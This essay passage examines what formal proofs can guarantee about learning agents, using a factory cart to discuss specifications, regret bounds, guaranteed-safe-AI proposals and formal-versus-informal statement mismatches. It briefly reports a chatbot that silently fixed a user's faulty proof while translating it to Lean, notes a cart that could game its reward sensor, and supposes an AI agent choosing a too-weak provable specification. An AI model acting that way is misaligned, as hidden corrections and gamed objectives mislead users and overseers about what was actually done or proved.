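Even if someone proved every missing link beneath the factory cart's neural network, down to the GPU's machine code, the chain would still need a top-level specification. CompCert's comes from two language definitions, one for C and one for assembly. seL4's is a list of system calls and their effects, and xv6's describes what may appear on a console. In each case, people had settled most of what the software should do before anyone tried to prove that it did so. The C standard is older than CompCert, and programmers need to know what a kernel's system calls do before they can write software for it.

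A learning agent has no comparable document, largely because people use learning for tasks they can't specify. If an engineer could write down which arrays of pixels show a person, the cart could apply that rule and wouldn't need a trained network. Developers instead collect labelled images and use the learning update to find parameters that give few errors on them. The labelled images can't replace the specification, because they don't determine the right answer for any other image. A network that had memorised them would make no errors on them but could still be wrong about other images.

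Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, which gave Mike Dodds's 2025 article for Galois, *Specifications Don't Exist*, its title. Cryptography is an exception. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, down to its Arm machine code. One property is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Cryptographers had spent decades working out definitions like this one. No similar set of definitions exists for "drives considerately" or "gives honest advice".

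### Four kinds of statement

People have proposed or proved several kinds of theorem that could go at the top of an agent's chain:

| Kind of statement | Example for the cart | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct execution of a named algorithm | The machine code computes the network's outputs and the learning update as their formulas define them | Whether the network has learned anything useful |
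| Safety property of the outputs | Whenever the distance sensor reads less than 2 metres, the motor command is "stop" | Whether the reading is right |
| Learning guarantee | Over T steps, the cart's total reward is at most 10√T below that of the best policy | Which steps go badly, and whether the factory meets the theorem's assumptions |
| Effect in the world | The cart never hits a person | Whether the model of the floor, the brakes and the people is accurate |

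Correct execution is closest to what people already prove. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project to build software that serves language models to many users, with machine-checked guarantees of correctness. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds it on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Keystone is meant to prevent faults such as an isolation failure between customers whose queries share a GPU. Such a failure could do serious damage however well the model behaves, so proving correct execution would be worthwhile even though the proof wouldn't cover the quality of the answers.

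A safety property of the outputs restricts what the agent does, and proving it doesn't require knowing why the network chose an output. A short program between the planner and the motor is enough to enforce the rule in the table. It replaces the planner's command with "stop" when the reading is too low. The proof would hold for any network, just as seL4's security theorems hold for any program running on it. This works when people can define the forbidden outputs using information available to the computer. For an agent built on a language model, they could define "never sends a file to an address outside this list" this way, but not "never misleads the user".

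To get from the motor command to the person, someone has to add physics. If the cart moves at speed v, takes d seconds to react and then slows down at a constant rate b, it stops after

```
v·d + v² / (2b)
```

A cart moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking deceleration b of 2 metres per second squared, has a stopping distance of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres. If it begins to react 2 metres from someone standing still, it stops 0.8 metres short. A proof assistant can check this argument and combine it with the theorem about the motor command. If oil on the floor reduces b to 0.5, the stopping distance becomes 4.2 metres and the cart hits the person. The theorem is still true, because it applies only to a floor on which b is 2.

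### What a regret bound permits

The learning guarantee needs a longer explanation, because it is the only one of the four that is specifically about learning. Regret is the reward an agent loses by having to learn. Over T steps in a given environment,

```
regret(T) = (expected total reward of the best policy) − (the agent's total reward)
```

The best policy here is the one that someone who already knew the environment would choose. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and a theorem limits the regret to 10√T:

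| Steps | Largest total loss allowed | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the theorem guarantees nothing, since an agent can't lose more than 1 per step. In later rows, the average loss allowed falls towards zero, so the agent's performance approaches that of the best policy, but the total loss allowed keeps growing. Over a million steps, the theorem allows the cart to lose 0.01 on every step, or to do perfectly on 990,000 steps and get nothing on the other 10,000. At one step per second, those 10,000 steps last nearly three hours out of eleven and a half days.

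The bound doesn't distinguish between kinds of loss either. If a late delivery and a collision both earn 0, the theorem allows 10,000 collisions. Changing the rewards doesn't help much. If a collision still earns 0, an on-time delivery earns 1, and a late one earns 0.999999, one collision counts as much as a million late deliveries. The theorem still allows 10,000 collisions, and it also allows every delivery to be late, because a million late deliveries reduce the total reward by only 1. The developers would need a separate safety property to rule out collisions.

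### What a regret bound assumes

A bound like this can't hold in every environment. Suppose the cart starts in front of two identical doors. One leads to the depot, where the cart earns 1 per step from then on, and the other leads to a stairwell, where it falls and earns 0 forever. Let q be the probability that the cart's program chooses the left door. If the stairs are on the left, the expected regret is q·T, and if they are on the right, it is (1 − q)·T. At least one of these is T/2 or more, which is 500,000 for a million steps. No program can therefore guarantee a regret of at most 10√T in both layouts.

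Theorists usually exclude such traps by assumption. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), analysed an algorithm called UCRL2 for Markov decision processes with S states and A actions. They proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

```
34 · D · S · √( A · T · ln(T/δ) )
```

D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for whichever pair of states takes longest. In the building with the stairwell, D is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. For the two-state cart, which can be running or stuck, S, A and D are all 2. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a million steps and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the lost reward to about 789,000, far above the 10,000 that 10√T would allow. The cart could therefore lose more than three-quarters of the possible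 reward without violating the theorem. After 100 million steps, the limit falls to about 9%. The algorithm would probably do far better than this in practice, but only the formula could go at the top of a proof chain.

The theorem also assumes that the cart can observe its current state, that the probabilities never change, and that the recorded reward measures what the factory's owner cares about. If the cart gets a reward whenever a shelf sensor detects a part, it could earn a perfect score by leaving the same part on the shelf.

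Some learning guarantees don't need fixed probabilities. Suppose the cart repeatedly chooses between two routes and finds out after each trip how well each would have gone. A simple method that gives more weight to the route that has done better so far has an expected regret of at most √(T·ln 2 / 2) for every sequence of rewards, or about 589 over a million trips. But this regret compares the cart with the better route under the traffic that actually occurred. If heavy use wears a route out, the comparison doesn't show how well the cart would have done by using the other route from the start.

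No proof about code can remove such assumptions. Two factories could give the cart exactly the same readings for a million steps before the floor of one collapses. The cart's program would do the same thing in both until then, so no fact about the program determines which factory it is in. Developers can add a monitor that detects when the cart gets stuck more often than it used to, and prove that the monitor works. But the monitor also relies on past readings, so it cannot tell the factories apart before the collapse either. A proof can bound the regret if the factory meets certain conditions, but someone has to inspect the factory to establish that it meets them.

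### The case for proving effects in the world

Some researchers still want theorems about effects in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably satisfies requirements written by people. They argue that this will soon be feasible because advanced AI can do the formal verification and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs). They also claim that this is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI.

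In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues gave proposals of this kind a common structure. A world model describes how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the agent meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. In the braking example, the formula for the stopping distance is the world model, "the cart never hits a person" is the specification, and the proof assistant is part of the verifier.

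The best argument for this approach is that people can't list in advance everything a very capable agent might do. A tester has to think of a bad plan to test for it, but a theorem covers all plans. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* makes this argument and suggests that formal verification may be the strongest protection against misbehaviour by superintelligent systems. It adds that the protection depends on what people manage to write down. seL4's developers didn't have to foresee attacks either, but their requirement was easier to write down than an agent's would be, since "may not write to this memory" is simple to define.

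### Objections about the world model

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols. He argues that the strongest guarantee anyone can prove about a physical system covers only a rough approximation of its behaviour over a short time. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, extends the objection to biology, saying that a proof about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology because nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

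In his reply, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries and more mathematically sophisticated AI systems within a decade, so the slow adoption of formal methods in the past is a poor guide. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't provide the missing biological knowledge.

Omohundro has a better answer, which is that engineers should use AI and formal methods to design better chips, so that the physical device provably behaves like the digital model. He gives this answer in his discussion of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Rowhammer seems at first to support Dickson because it defeats proofs about software, which assume that memory keeps its contents.

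That response works for things people manufacture. Engineers can choose the materials and layout of a chip, or of part of a factory, to suit a model. If a fence surrounds the cart's whole track and opening the gate cuts the power, the safety argument needs a model of the fence, the gate, the switch and the distance the cart rolls after losing power. It doesn't need a model of how people walk or a theorem about the neural network. Engineers can't simplify a human body or a stock market this way. Proofs of physical safety therefore look most promising where people can limit an agent to surroundings built for the purpose, and least promising for a general assistant that advises millions of people.

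*Formal Verification is Overrated* also raises an objection about competition. The speaker broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He thinks that if some developers build only verified tools, others will build generally capable AI and outcompete them. The cheap proofs of 2026 don't solve this problem, because they make verified tools less expensive, but the tools still do less than a general agent.

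Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast about the effort needed for proofs has held up well. AI agents wrote the proofs for xv6 and libsignal, including about 6.5 million lines for libsignal. Both projects' theorems cover only what happens inside computers and in the messages between them. The 2026 proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can do the proving, but they provide almost none about world models.

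Some researchers make a more modest case for formal methods. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that a proof leaves an attacker to look for vulnerabilities only in side channels, such as timing, and in the gap between the specification and the world. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) calls a proof's assumptions "the conditions under which formal evidence is meaningful" rather than weaknesses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that proofs will secure many vulnerable components but not eliminate all risks.

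ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* leaves the question open, listing "What systems and behaviours are we able to model formally?" as a research question for its theory teams. The programme's proposed applications include software verification, hardware security and cyber-physical control, which would cover a machine like the cart.

### When the formal statement differs from the intended one

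Even when people agree on a requirement, they may write it down wrongly. Xena's first test for AI-written Lean code is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The post illustrates this with an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be written as

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3:   aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it's false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake at once. Longer statements are harder to check. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The post's author had not met anyone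 who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

A proof can also be attached to the wrong statement. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. In around 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the main theorem had been proved in Lean.

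According to the Xena post, the strongest evidence that the classification theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This makes sense for a theorem of the form "every finite simple group is on this list". If a wrong definition removed a group from the list, the statement would be false and unprovable, so a successful proof is good evidence that the statement isn't too strong. But if a wrong definition added something to the list, the statement would be weaker and still provable, so the proof is no evidence that the statement is strong enough.

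The dangerous mistakes in an agent's specification are the ones that make it too weak. Suppose, for example, that it requires a cart to stay at least 2 metres from every person in its list of detected people. If the cart's camera is broken, the list is empty, and the cart satisfies the requirement even while driving into a crowd. The requirement would be easy to prove, and an AI agent told to find a provable specification might well choose it.

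Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, examine mismatches between a written proof and its Lean version. In one example, a user gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the user asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, so the user could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

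They found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because it adds up a different series. Another estimate has an extra quantity in its Lean version and is proved differently there. The Lean code does establish the final theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues argue that it can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

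An incorrect English explanation of a proof doesn't weaken the proof chain's guarantee, which depends on the final formal statement. It becomes a problem when engineers build on the explanation. Suppose the cart's documentation says the error in its estimated position is at most 5 centimetres, while the Lean lemma proves only a 10-centimetre bound. Either bound may be enough to show that the cart stays in its lane. But if another team used the documentation to design a robot arm that takes parts off the cart, they would be relying on a bound nobody has proved.

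Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, since resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A translator can still ask the author of a particular sentence what it means, but whoever wrote an agent's requirements may not know. The factory's owner might never have considered whether "too close" applies to someone who reaches out to take a part from the moving cart, and writing the formal statement forces a decision.

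Chaudhuri and colleagues keep that decision separate from the proving. A person guides one agent in writing the specification. Other agents then search for proofs, which count only if Lean's checker accepts them against the approved specification. This prevents the provers from weakening a theorem. People must still trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, roughly as many as for xv6.

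An approved specification can be tested on systems known to be bad, much as LARK's developers tested their tool on deliberately broken GPU programs. For the cart, these might include one that never moves, one that drives with its camera covered, and one that pushes people aside with the part it is carrying. If the specification allows any of these, its writers have to revise it before anyone works on the proof.
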